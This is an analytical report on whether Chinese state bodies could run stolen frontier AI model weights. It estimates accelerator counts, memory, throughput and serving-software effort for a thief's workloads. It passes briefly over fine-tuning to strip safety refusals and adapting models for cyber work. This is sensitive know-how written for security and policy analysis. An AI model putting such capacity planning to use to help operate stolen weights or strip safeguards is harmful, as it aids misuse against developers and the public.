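# Computing Power and Engineers as Limits on Which State Body Could Run a Stolen Frontier AI Model

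## What it takes to use stolen weights, and which bodies might try

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection. The trained weights hold most of what the developer paid for, so a state that copied them would avoid most of the expense.

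An intelligence service that stole a model's weights would still need specialised chips, software and people to run the model, and it may be short of any of these. It might then have to pass the weights, or the work of running them, to another organisation. More people would then know about the theft, and a second institution would have a say in how to use the model. China worries American officials most in this respect, and its military, ministries, universities and companies differ a great deal in what they own and whom they employ.

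### Why a file of weights does nothing by itself

The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on government approval of advanced models, says that a trained model is stored in "what amounts to a single computer file" and that access to the file is "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) makes the narrower claim that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The narrower claim is better because the file does nothing by itself.

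A program that runs a model first splits the user's text into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. It turns each token into a row of numbers and multiplies those by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model this way is called inference. The file of weights does not contain the program, and it may not fully specify the model's architecture, meaning the order and shape of the multiplications. Inference on a large model also needs accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series, which ordinary office computers lack.

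Lacking the model's architecture would probably be a small obstacle for a state. RAND judged that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and that it is harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post on attackers' motives, takes the same view and adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. A reader of the post pointed out that the file format matters, since a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a saved model that includes its structure. A few competent engineers could solve that problem, but a shortage of accelerators would be harder to work around.

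### Loading, serving and adapting

"Using" a stolen model can mean three rather different jobs.

The smallest operation is to load one complete copy of the weights across enough accelerators to answer requests. The limit is mostly memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes, far more than any single accelerator holds. Engineers can shrink that by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality. At four bits, the same model fits in half a terabyte. Many recent models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the weights for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but hardly reduces the memory required, because any part may be needed for the next token. One copy would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers, or for specialists who only want to learn what a rival's model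 can do.

Serving many requests takes more resources. A ministry that wanted to give thousands of analysts access to the model, or have it translate intercepted messages around the clock, would need many copies. It would also need serving software, which spreads a model over many accelerators and schedules incoming requests, and staff to keep the system running when hardware fails. The users would almost certainly be inside the state. Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access, since it would lack the chips and economies of scale to undercut the original developer. Selling access would also risk exposure, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase and then test a suspicious service with that phrase. The internal use that Banerjee takes most seriously is AI research, where a lagging country might steal an unreleased model to speed up its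 own work. This would be a heavy workload, run by people who already build models.

Adapting the model means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning, a further round of training that alters a finished model's behaviour or skills. A thief's most obvious reason would be to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how users of freely downloadable models already do this. It notes that many people lack the skill or the motive, but that determined actors are a concern. Teaching a model something new, such as the technical vocabulary of a missile programme, is more demanding. Somebody has to assemble the training material and check the results, and training needs more memory than inference because the computer must keep extra numbers for each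 weight it changes.

One organisation need not do all these jobs. A service could load a copy in its own building but depend on outsiders to adapt it, or it could adapt a model but be able to serve only a few dozen people.

### The Chinese candidates

In the armed forces, the most likely thief is the Cyberspace Force, which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Beijing created it in April 2024, when it broke up the Strategic Support Force.

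The civilian candidate is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which oversees China's intelligence and secret police apparatus (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in an official journal in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen's article shows that the ministry's leadership knows of both models, but he was warning of a threat to China, so it is not evidence of a plan to steal either one.

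Defence universities do military research and train officers and engineers. The best known is the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which built the Tianhe supercomputers. State laboratories such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have trained their own large models. Companies with their own clouds, such as Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, rent out computing power and employ engineers who run large models for customers every day.

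The state bodies best at stealing a model may well not be the ones best at running it. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, described a Chinese regulation under which any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country must report newly found software flaws to the government, which hands them to its offensive cyber units. This gives the intelligence services an excellent supply of ways into foreign networks, but it doesn't give them the accelerators needed to run a stolen model.

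### What is known about weight theft

There is no public record of a state doing any of this. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have surfaced in 2026. RAND counted at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both ended up in public circulation, which an intelligence service would want to avoid if it meant to keep a model to itself.

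The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A government that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and victims can be slow to notice. Nevo recalled the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service used a corrupted software update to enter more than 200 chosen organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Investigators estimated that the intruders had access for about 14 months before they were detected, and outsiders still do not fully know what they took.

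The leading developers' defences do not offer much reassurance either. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, the company had already called state attackers with novel chains of software exploits "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer met the standard for defending against them.

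Several other incidents of 2026 involved distillation, which can resemble weight theft but leaves the original weights in place. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes it as capturing a model's outputs to train a different model. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about the practice in September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they accused six firms, all based in China, of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) covered an allegation that distillation also feeds military systems. For a body short of hardware, distillation has an advantage over theft, because the firm that trains the new model can choose a size that suits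 its own chips.

Criminals also get around the hardware problem by stealing access to models that others run. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two intrusions at a company that runs models for thousands of customers. The hackers took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data"; Greig does not mention weights. Greig also relayed a warning from Google's investigators about gangs that hijack a company's paid access to AI models and run up charges, in some incidents of more than $100,000 in a day. The victim's supplier provides the accelerators, software and engineers. A spy service could do the same, but it would have to send its secrets to the supplier's computers, and the supplier could cut it off at any moment.

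No theft has been confirmed, so the evidence on what a thief could do is indirect. It comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. The comparison is fairly close. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and expect stolen weights to pose similar risks to open weights. But the comparison probably overstates a thief's capability. Publishers of open models usually supply working inference code and state the model's size, and thousands of outside engineers then adapt the model to different chips, while a thief would have to do that work in secret.

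Procurement notices, which are published requests for bids or announcements that a supplier has won a contract, are the main public evidence of what computing hardware each Chinese body owns. A list of notices can overstate what a unit has, because a request does not prove that the machines arrived, or understate it, because the most sensitive purchases may never be made public.

### Is running the model the cheap part?

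Two writers have given nearly opposite answers. Nevo argued that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars and then faces only trivial costs. Nevo estimated that inference on a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and called the compute involved "negligible." A thief might have to work out the architecture and would need some understanding of machine learning, but Nevo considered these fairly minor compared with producing the weights. The argument reflects a fear of catastrophic misuse, which an attacker might need to carry out only once, so it would make little difference if the developer released a better model a few months later.

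OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was the first of its "reasoning" models, which do better on hard problems when they spend more computing power on each one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered what would follow if training stayed at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power spent on each use grew a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which was falling about fourfold every year, and would still have to pay for inference. Running the model on anything like the scale of the leading commercial services would cost far more than training it had.

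Nevo gives the cost of a single token, while Ord gives the total cost of a very large number of them. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost $5,000, and it would take more than 15 trillion to match the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training. A small team of hackers would never come near that number, but a whole government using the model daily might, particularly with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

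Ord's premise has held only in part. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have kept training larger models and have also raised the computing spent on each answer, so the weights have become both more valuable to steal and more expensive to use. Both arguments are in dollars, which suits a company that can buy or rent whatever it needs. A Chinese service may have the money but lack the accelerators, in which case it is more useful to estimate how many a given workload takes.

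A service short of computing power could still use the model by giving each question less computing than the developer would and accepting worse answers. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold change in inference computing has about the same effect as a fivefold change in training computing (0.7 of an order of magnitude). A body that could give each question only a hundredth of the developer's computing would therefore get results like those of a model trained with about 25 times less. Ord cautions against relying too heavily on the formula because the effect varies so much between tasks. It is largest where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and some programming, and programming is much of what a cyber unit would want the model for.

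## How many accelerators a copy and a workload need

The memory a model needs sets the minimum number of accelerators that can run it. A body needs more once many people or programs use the model at the same time, and how many more depends on throughput, the number of tokens the hardware can produce each second. The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot calculate either number exactly for the models most worth stealing. DeepSeek's V4 models are the best available stand-in, because DeepSeek publishes their sizes and independent testers have measured them on several kinds of chip.

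### Memory for one copy

To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in the accelerators' own fast memory. The amount it takes up is roughly

> (weights × bytes per weight) + (working memory per token × tokens per request × simultaneous requests)

The first bracket stays the same however many people use the model, but the second grows with use because the program stores numbers for every token of every text it is processing.

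*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights to produce each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. At eight bits (one byte) per weight, V4-Pro fills 1.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 of them. Manufacturers usually sell H200s in servers of eight, so the buyer would need two servers. At four bits per weight, V4-Pro shrinks to 0.8 terabytes and fits in one server, which has about 1.13 terabytes of memory.

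The version people download is close to the four-bit case. The model's Hugging Face page, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists four bits for the "experts", the blocks of weights the model switches between, and eight bits for most of the rest. The files total 865 gigabytes, according to the news site 4o4-ai. That leaves about 260 gigabytes of an H200 server free for working memory.

The table applies the same rule to V4-Flash and to an imaginary closed model with five trillion weights. It counts weights only.

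| Model | Bits per weight | Size of weights | H200s to hold them | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (284 billion) | 8 | 284 GB | 3 | 1 |
| V4-Flash (284 billion) | 4 | 142 GB | 2 | 1 |
| V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 8 | 1.6 TB | 12 | 2 |
| V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 4 | 0.8 TB | 6 | 1 |
| Imaginary closed model (5 trillion) | 16 | 10 TB | 71 | 9 |
| Imaginary closed model (5 trillion) | 8 | 5 TB | 36 | 5 |
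| Imaginary closed model (5 trillion) | 4 | 2.5 TB | 18 | 3 |

Five trillion is deliberately high. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a hardware study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. Anthropic publishes no figure for either model. By the memory rule, Kimi K3 at four bits would need ten H200s, but Quilici and colleagues judged that chips of that generation would have to work in groups of 32 to serve it quickly. The minimum number of chips that can hold a model may therefore be too few to run it well.

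A thief also cannot assume that a stolen model will work well at four bits. DeepSeek trained V4 to tolerate the lower precision, but a thief would have to compress a finished model and check how much quality it had lost. Four-bit storage saves more memory than time. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips have the same peak speed multiplying a four-bit number by an eight-bit number as multiplying two eight-bit numbers.

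A copy needs more chips when each chip has less memory. Huawei's older Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, so just loading the V4-Pro download would take 14 chips, which requires two eight-chip servers. Processing queries would take additional memory.

### Working memory

The stored numbers in the second bracket, which engineers call the key-value cache, let the program avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. A common design stores a "key" and a "value" for each token in every layer of the model. Each consists of eight groups of 128 numbers at two bytes per number, so the pair takes 4,096 bytes per token per layer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 61 layers for V4-Pro, which would therefore need about 250 kilobytes per token with this design. A single request containing a million tokens, the length of several long books, would take 250 gigabytes, or almost the memory of two H200s.

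V4-Pro compresses the stored numbers to about 2 per cent of that, or roughly 5 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed about ten times as much. V4-Flash needs about 7 per cent of V3.2's amount, or about 3.5 kilobytes per token.

Real software uses more memory per token than the formula gives. In Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark*, a software vendor's comparison of ways to run V4-Flash, one serving program used about 9.5 kilobytes per token, nearly three times the formula's figure. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server of eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip with about twice the memory of the H200, could keep about 43 million tokens in fast memory while running V4-Pro. At 5 kilobytes each, the space left after loading the weights should have held several times as many. Measured figures are therefore a safer guide than the formula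 for planning a large service.

A closed model may use much more memory per token than V4-Pro. If it stored 250 kilobytes per token, ten requests of 100,000 tokens each would fill 250 gigabytes, nearly all the free memory on the H200 server in the example. This would matter little to a team asking short questions, but a group that wanted the model to read whole code libraries or long case files would have to buy more chips.

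### From memory speed to simultaneous users

When a server handles only one request, its speed is limited mainly by how fast its chips can read their memory, because producing each token requires reading every active weight once. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights. An H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them reads about 38. V4-Pro's active weights take up 49 gigabytes at eight bits per weight, so the server's maximum is nearly 800 tokens per second.

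Real systems fall far short of this ceiling, partly because the chips exchange results at every layer and wait for one another. Helix ran V4-Flash on four Nvidia workstation cards and got 39 tokens per second for a single request, compared with the formula's figure of about 550.

The server can use most of its remaining capacity by handling several requests together, which engineers call batching. The chips read each weight once and apply it to every request in the batch, so an extra request adds little time. Helix's four cards produced a total of 258 tokens per second with eight requests at a time and 349 with sixteen, or about 22 per user. With 32 requests, the total dropped to 237, or about seven per user.

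A mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches than other models to get the same benefit. V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts in a layer, so even in a batch of 64 requests, the average expert processes only one token each time its weights are read. Operators can solve this by spreading the experts over many servers and pooling all users' requests. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, found that this raises the output of each server as well as the total. An organisation with a single server therefore gets less out of each chip than a cloud company with hundreds.

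Developers can also get more output from each reading of the weights. The final version of V4-Pro, released in August 2026, has a small extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions in one pass and keeps the correct ones.

The number of users a server can support is its output in tokens per second divided by the speed each user needs, provided the working memory for that many users fits. DeepSeek measured its own service over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, when it ran the V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, an older chip than the H200. A server that was writing answers produced about 14,800 tokens per second, according to the copy of the figures in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, and each user received 20 to 22 per second. Each of these servers was therefore writing about 700 answers at once. Including the servers that only read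 users' prompts, the average was closer to 400 per server.

A single server running a newer and larger model does much worse. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, a benchmark of the August 2026 version, gives about 79 simultaneous requests at 19 tokens per second each on H200s. The number rises to about 117 at 13 tokens per second each and falls to 52 at 26. The table's throughput per chip fits a single eight-chip server, so such a server generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second. The test used prompts and answers of about a thousand tokens each. DeepSeek's service in 2025 produced about five times as many answers per server, but it used a smaller model, hundreds of servers working together and highly tuned software.

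### Why agents need more

An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task by itself, running tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. At every step, the program sends the model a growing history of the work so far. Quilici and colleagues recorded real coding sessions and found that half of the requests to V4-Pro contained more than 88,000 tokens, while half of the replies had 413 or fewer. Most of the history is already in the server's working memory, and the server has to either keep it there or compute it again.

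*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many such agents different chips can support. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the server becomes too slow. Its sessions are shorter than those of Quilici and colleagues. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, requests average about 27,000 tokens, with pauses of about a second for the agent's tools to run. For V4-Pro at the slowest permitted speed, NVIDIA reported 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a newer chip that it sells in racks of 72. One H200 server would therefore support about 11 agents, and one GB300 rack more than 4,000.

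The gap is probably less than 40-fold. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warned that they might have more room for improvement. Eleven agents with 27,000 tokens each hold only about 300,000 tokens, far too few to fill the free memory on an H200 server, so slow processing of long prompts or poorly tuned software seems a likelier limit than memory. The sources also differ on the lowest speed target. Artificial Analysis and one Nvidia post give 20 tokens per second per agent, but the post with the per-chip figures gives 30.

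Still, the newer chips can serve more users at once. In tests with longer sessions, SemiAnalysis found that H200s served V4-Pro at a competitive cost with few users but ran short of memory with many. Moving the overflow to the server's ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays. Eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once.

A body with few chips can also handle more work by running it more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured about 65,000 tokens per second per chip on GB200s, the predecessors of the GB300, counting both input and output, when each agent received 100 tokens per second. When each agent received 200, the total fell to about 3,000 per chip. Translating intercepted messages overnight does not require quick answers, so a service could run such work very slowly and fit much more of it onto the same machines.

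### Four sizes of workload

The table below combines these measurements. It assumes roughly four-bit weights and the measured H200 speeds for V4-Pro. The hypothetical five-trillion-weight model uses the same share of its weights for each token as V4-Pro, so it needs about three times as many chips for the same output.

| Workload | H200s for V4-Pro | H200s for a 5-trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
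| Analyst team, about 50 questions at once | 8 | 24 to 40 |
| 500 cyber or coding agents, running continuously | about 360 | about 1,100 |
| 10,000 agents doing AI research | about 7,100 | about 22,000 |
| National chat service, 93,000 answers at once | 2,000 to 9,400 | 6,000 to 29,000 |

Memory determines how many accelerators the analyst team needs. If each analyst spends a tenth of the working day waiting for answers, a server that can handle 50 questions at once is enough for about 500 people, so a team of 50 would leave it mostly idle. The team would need a second server only to run a larger model or to have a backup if the first broke down.

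Some harmful uses need even less computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns would have needed if the attackers had used models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, would have been enough for even the highest estimate. Puri concedes that models this small have not been fully proven capable of such campaigns. But if they are, a service with only a few old chips has no reason to steal a frontier model for this work.

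The type of chip matters most for the continuous agents. At 1.4 agents per chip, 500 agents need about 360 H200s, or 45 servers. Better tuning could cut that considerably. Seven servers would be enough if agents were as easy to serve as the short questions in SemiAnalysis' test, but that is an optimistic limit. The same agents would need about nine GB300s, a small part of one rack, or two ordinary servers of B300s.

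Such a group's electricity use would not reveal it. NVIDIA reported about 2,600 agents per megawatt of chip power on H200s, so 500 agents would draw less than 200 kilowatts before cooling and other equipment. The servers could also be spread over several sites, which Ord points out is much easier for inference than for training. Each site would need a complete copy of the weights, though, and each extra copy would also have to be guarded.

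The national service is sized to match DeepSeek's own in February 2025, which produced 168 billion tokens in a day, or about 1.9 million per second. At 21 tokens per second for each user, that is about 93,000 answers in progress at any moment. DeepSeek's service used 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak, or roughly 1,800 to 2,200 chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The higher figure in the table is for a less skilled operator running V4-Pro on separate H200 servers at the speed SemiAnalysis measured. The difference between the two, several thousand chips, is due largely to software and engineers.

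Automated AI research could use almost any number of chips. Ten thousand agents is an arbitrary and modest figure. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it, but a thief that takes the weights does not get those chips. The research agents would also compete for hardware with the experiments they design, because testing a new training method requires training a model. If each task needed a hundred times as much computing, as Ord considers possible, the same chips would support a hundredth as many agents.

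### What one valuable task costs

In July 2026 Anthropic announced a result of the kind a signals intelligence service would want. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The agents shared their ideas, and one found a way to use the crucial idea after another had dismissed it as unworkable. Their supervisor was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The effort took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of usage at Anthropic's prices.

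SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs a very large cloud company $1.22 an hour to own and run. At that rate, the HAWK attack's $100,000 price would buy 82,000 chip-hours. This overstates the hardware used, because the price also covers the developer's research and profit. If every user had paid list price, DeepSeek's revenue in early 2025 would have been about six and a half times its hardware costs. If the same ratio applies, the HAWK attack took about 12,700 chip-hours, or some 210 H200s running for 60 hours.

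The other way is to count tokens. Anthropic did not give a token count for HAWK, but a companion attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher cost about the same and used one billion output tokens. Eleven agents on an H200 server, each writing 20 tokens per second, would need 53 days, or about 10,000 chip-hours, to produce that many. The two estimates are surprisingly close given how rough both are. The token-based estimate assumes a model the size of V4-Pro, and Mythos is probably larger, so the true figure may be two or three times higher.

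A service with a single copy could therefore do this job in about two months, using either V4-Pro on eight H200s or a five-trillion-weight model on 24. V4-Pro would take little more than a day on the 360 H200s that the group of continuous agents needs.

The $100,000 covers only a successful attempt, and a service would also have to pay for failed ones. In Anthropic's first attempts at AES, the model judged the task hopeless and did little work on it until a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas. The model then worked for about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct. A shortage of cryptographers might well limit a service attempting this kind of work before a shortage of chips did.

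### Nevo and Ord by workload

For one valuable task, Nevo is right that running a stolen model costs a negligible amount compared with making it. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* puts the cost of running a model at half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. Anthropic's AES attack cost about $100 per million output tokens, twenty times as much, partly because the total includes the text the agents had to read. Even so, the attack's total cost of $100,000 is only about 0.13% of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. For ordinary questions, Nevo's figure now looks too high. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running V4-Pro on H200s at about $1 per million tokens, counting both prompts and answers.

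Ord's argument holds only if the workload is very large, and probably only if models also do much more computing for each answer. DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 cost about $87,000 a day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, or $32 million a year. At that rate, the service would have taken almost two and a half years to cost as much as training GPT-4. If each answer had used a hundred times as much computing, as in Ord's scenario, the service would have reached that total in nine days, but it would have needed about 180,000 chips instead of 1,800.

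The cost of running several hundred agents continuously also supports Nevo. Using SemiAnalysis' figure for ownership cost, 360 H200s cost less than $4 million a year, which any major intelligence service could afford if it could get the chips.

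## Serving software and the move to different chips

The chip counts above assume software that already runs well on the chips. That assumption is reasonable for Nvidia's H200, which outside engineers have supported for years. But a Chinese service may have Huawei's Ascend chips or a mix of makes, while the stolen model's developer wrote its software for other hardware. Moving a model to a different chip has taken anything from one researcher to a large company team, and doing it poorly can cut each chip's output severalfold.

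### What serving software does

At the lowest level, serving software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip. Many models can use standard kernels, but a new design often needs new ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model would otherwise have run as hundreds of small operations, so the company's engineers wrote kernels that combine several of them. This saves time because the chip avoids writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back. One step in V4 compresses the numbers stored for earlier tokens. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang, reported in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) that its combined kernel for this step ran more than ten times faster than a simple version.

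The software also divides the model among chips. The obvious way is to cut each layer into slices, one per chip, and combine the chips' results after every layer. A mixture-of-experts model can instead be divided by putting whole experts on different chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) compared the two methods on Nvidia H100s. The second, with its accompanying improvements, generated 5.2 times as many tokens per server as the first. This method needs the load balanced across chips, because a few experts receive far more tokens than the rest and every other chip has to wait for the busiest one. Better balancing made the system generate tokens about two and a half times as fast.

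Large services usually read prompts on one group of servers and write answers on another. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic, and if the same chips do both, a long new prompt can hold up hundreds of half-finished answers. The first group passes the stored numbers, called the key-value cache, to the second. The software must also keep track of the cache so that two requests that begin with the same text can share the work. V4 keeps its cache in three forms, plus two stores of half-finished compression results, and the SGLang engineers had to design a new system to keep all five consistent.

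Finally, the system needs a way to recover from crashes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips at a university in Shenzhen. Under sustained load, low-level chip errors repeatedly crashed the program. Yu added a separate watchdog to restart the service and limited how many requests it handled at once.

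### Faults that do not stop the program

A badly ported model can crash, which is easy to notice, but it can also keep running and write fluent text that is worse than it should be or plainly wrong.

This happened to Nvidia on its own chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, contained a kernel built for layers 4,096 numbers wide. V4-Pro's layers are 7,168 wide, so a check in the program stopped it from running the model. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without extending the kernel to handle the wider layers. For more than a week afterwards, the program produced corrupt output when it ran V4-Pro under default settings, until SemiAnalysis found the cause and supplied a fix.

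*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar problem in moving the smaller V4 model to the MI250, an older AMD chip. An early version generated 60 tokens per second, but one part was returning zeros and another was reading blocks of weights in the wrong order. After both errors were fixed, the speed fell to about 15 tokens per second. Huang then tested the model by asking about the capital of France, and warned that such a short test cannot show that the model handles long texts correctly.

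Anthropic had this kind of trouble with Claude, which its own engineers designed. The company serves Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. In September 2025 it published an account of three overlapping faults that had degraded some answers over several weeks. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another came from a bug in the compiler for Google's chips, the program that translates code into instructions for them. The engineers had the original code, copies that worked correctly on other chips and a stream of complaints from users, but still needed weeks to separate the causes.

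Even if the calculation is correct, a model can fail because the software around it formats requests wrongly. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer described running Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, on vLLM, another open-source serving program. The test gave the model more than 1,200 occasions to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, but only 218 calls worked. The fault was in the software rather than the weights. It left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and it mangled some earlier messages. After the engineer and Kimi's developers fixed this, about 1,000 calls worked and roughly 300 failed, some because the model called tools it had not been offered. The developer's own service prevents that with a separate component, which does not come with the weights.

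Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, later tested other companies that served its models and found widespread differences from its own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traced many of the complaints to wrong settings for how the model picks its next token. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for such companies, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. These commercial providers had strong reasons to serve the models correctly, so an intelligence service new to the work would probably make similar mistakes.

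A slightly degraded model could still summarise intercepted messages well enough. Degradation matters much more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because a failed tool call early on can spoil everything that follows.

### What a closed model leaves out

Everyone in these examples except Anthropic could start from the published code of an open-weight model, and some could ask the developer's engineers for help, but a thief might have neither the code nor the help.

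Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow a thief down. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that rebuilding the rest from the weights alone could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novel features the design had. That range is too wide to be informative, but the same participant gave a more useful example. Outsiders needed a fair amount of work to run Google's open Gemma model properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a first, faulty implementation.

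If the thief had also taken the developer's code, as Banerjee thinks likely, most of the uncertainty about the model's design would disappear. The code would help less with speed, because a frontier developer tunes its kernels to particular chips and the network that connects them, and probably relies on internal tools that a thief would not think to copy. An engineer in China could learn from code written for Google's chips what the model is supposed to calculate, but would have to rewrite the fast kernels for Ascend chips.

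Without the developer's help, a thief also has more trouble telling whether the model is running correctly. The vLLM engineer knew that 218 tool calls was a bad result because Moonshot's own service had made about 1,300 on the same test. Someone running a stolen copy of a publicly sold model could make a similar comparison. With an unreleased model, the thief would have no public service to compare against and could mistake a software bug for a weakness of the model.

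### How long outsiders took to match DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models provide the best evidence on the engineering involved, because several teams have moved them to different hardware and published the results.

The SGLang team had the easiest conditions. In early May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek measured the service described earlier, LMSYS reported that SGLang could run DeepSeek's V3 model nearly as well as DeepSeek itself. On 12 servers with eight H100s each, it processed 52,300 input tokens per second per server and generated 22,300 output tokens. The output rate was higher than DeepSeek's 14,800, but the prompts were shorter. In a closer comparison, which partly simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques, LMSYS came within 7 per cent of DeepSeek's own test result. The system was slow to respond, taking two to five seconds to begin an answer, and could not yet handle long texts on that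 many chips.

This work was fast, but DeepSeek had done much of it in advance. The company had released its libraries for matrix multiplication, load balancing and communication between the model's experts, and SGLang used all three. LMSYS also thanks about 40 people by name, including engineers at Nvidia and LinkedIn. A small secret team could use the same public libraries for a stolen model only to the extent that the model's design resembled DeepSeek's.

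Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, which use the company's CANN software layer instead of Nvidia's CUDA, took a larger organisation. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Huawei's AI research teams worked until 30 April to make inference on the Ascend 910B and 910C meet customers' needs. He did not say how many engineers this involved. Huawei had the advantages of understanding these chips better than anyone and working with an openly documented model.

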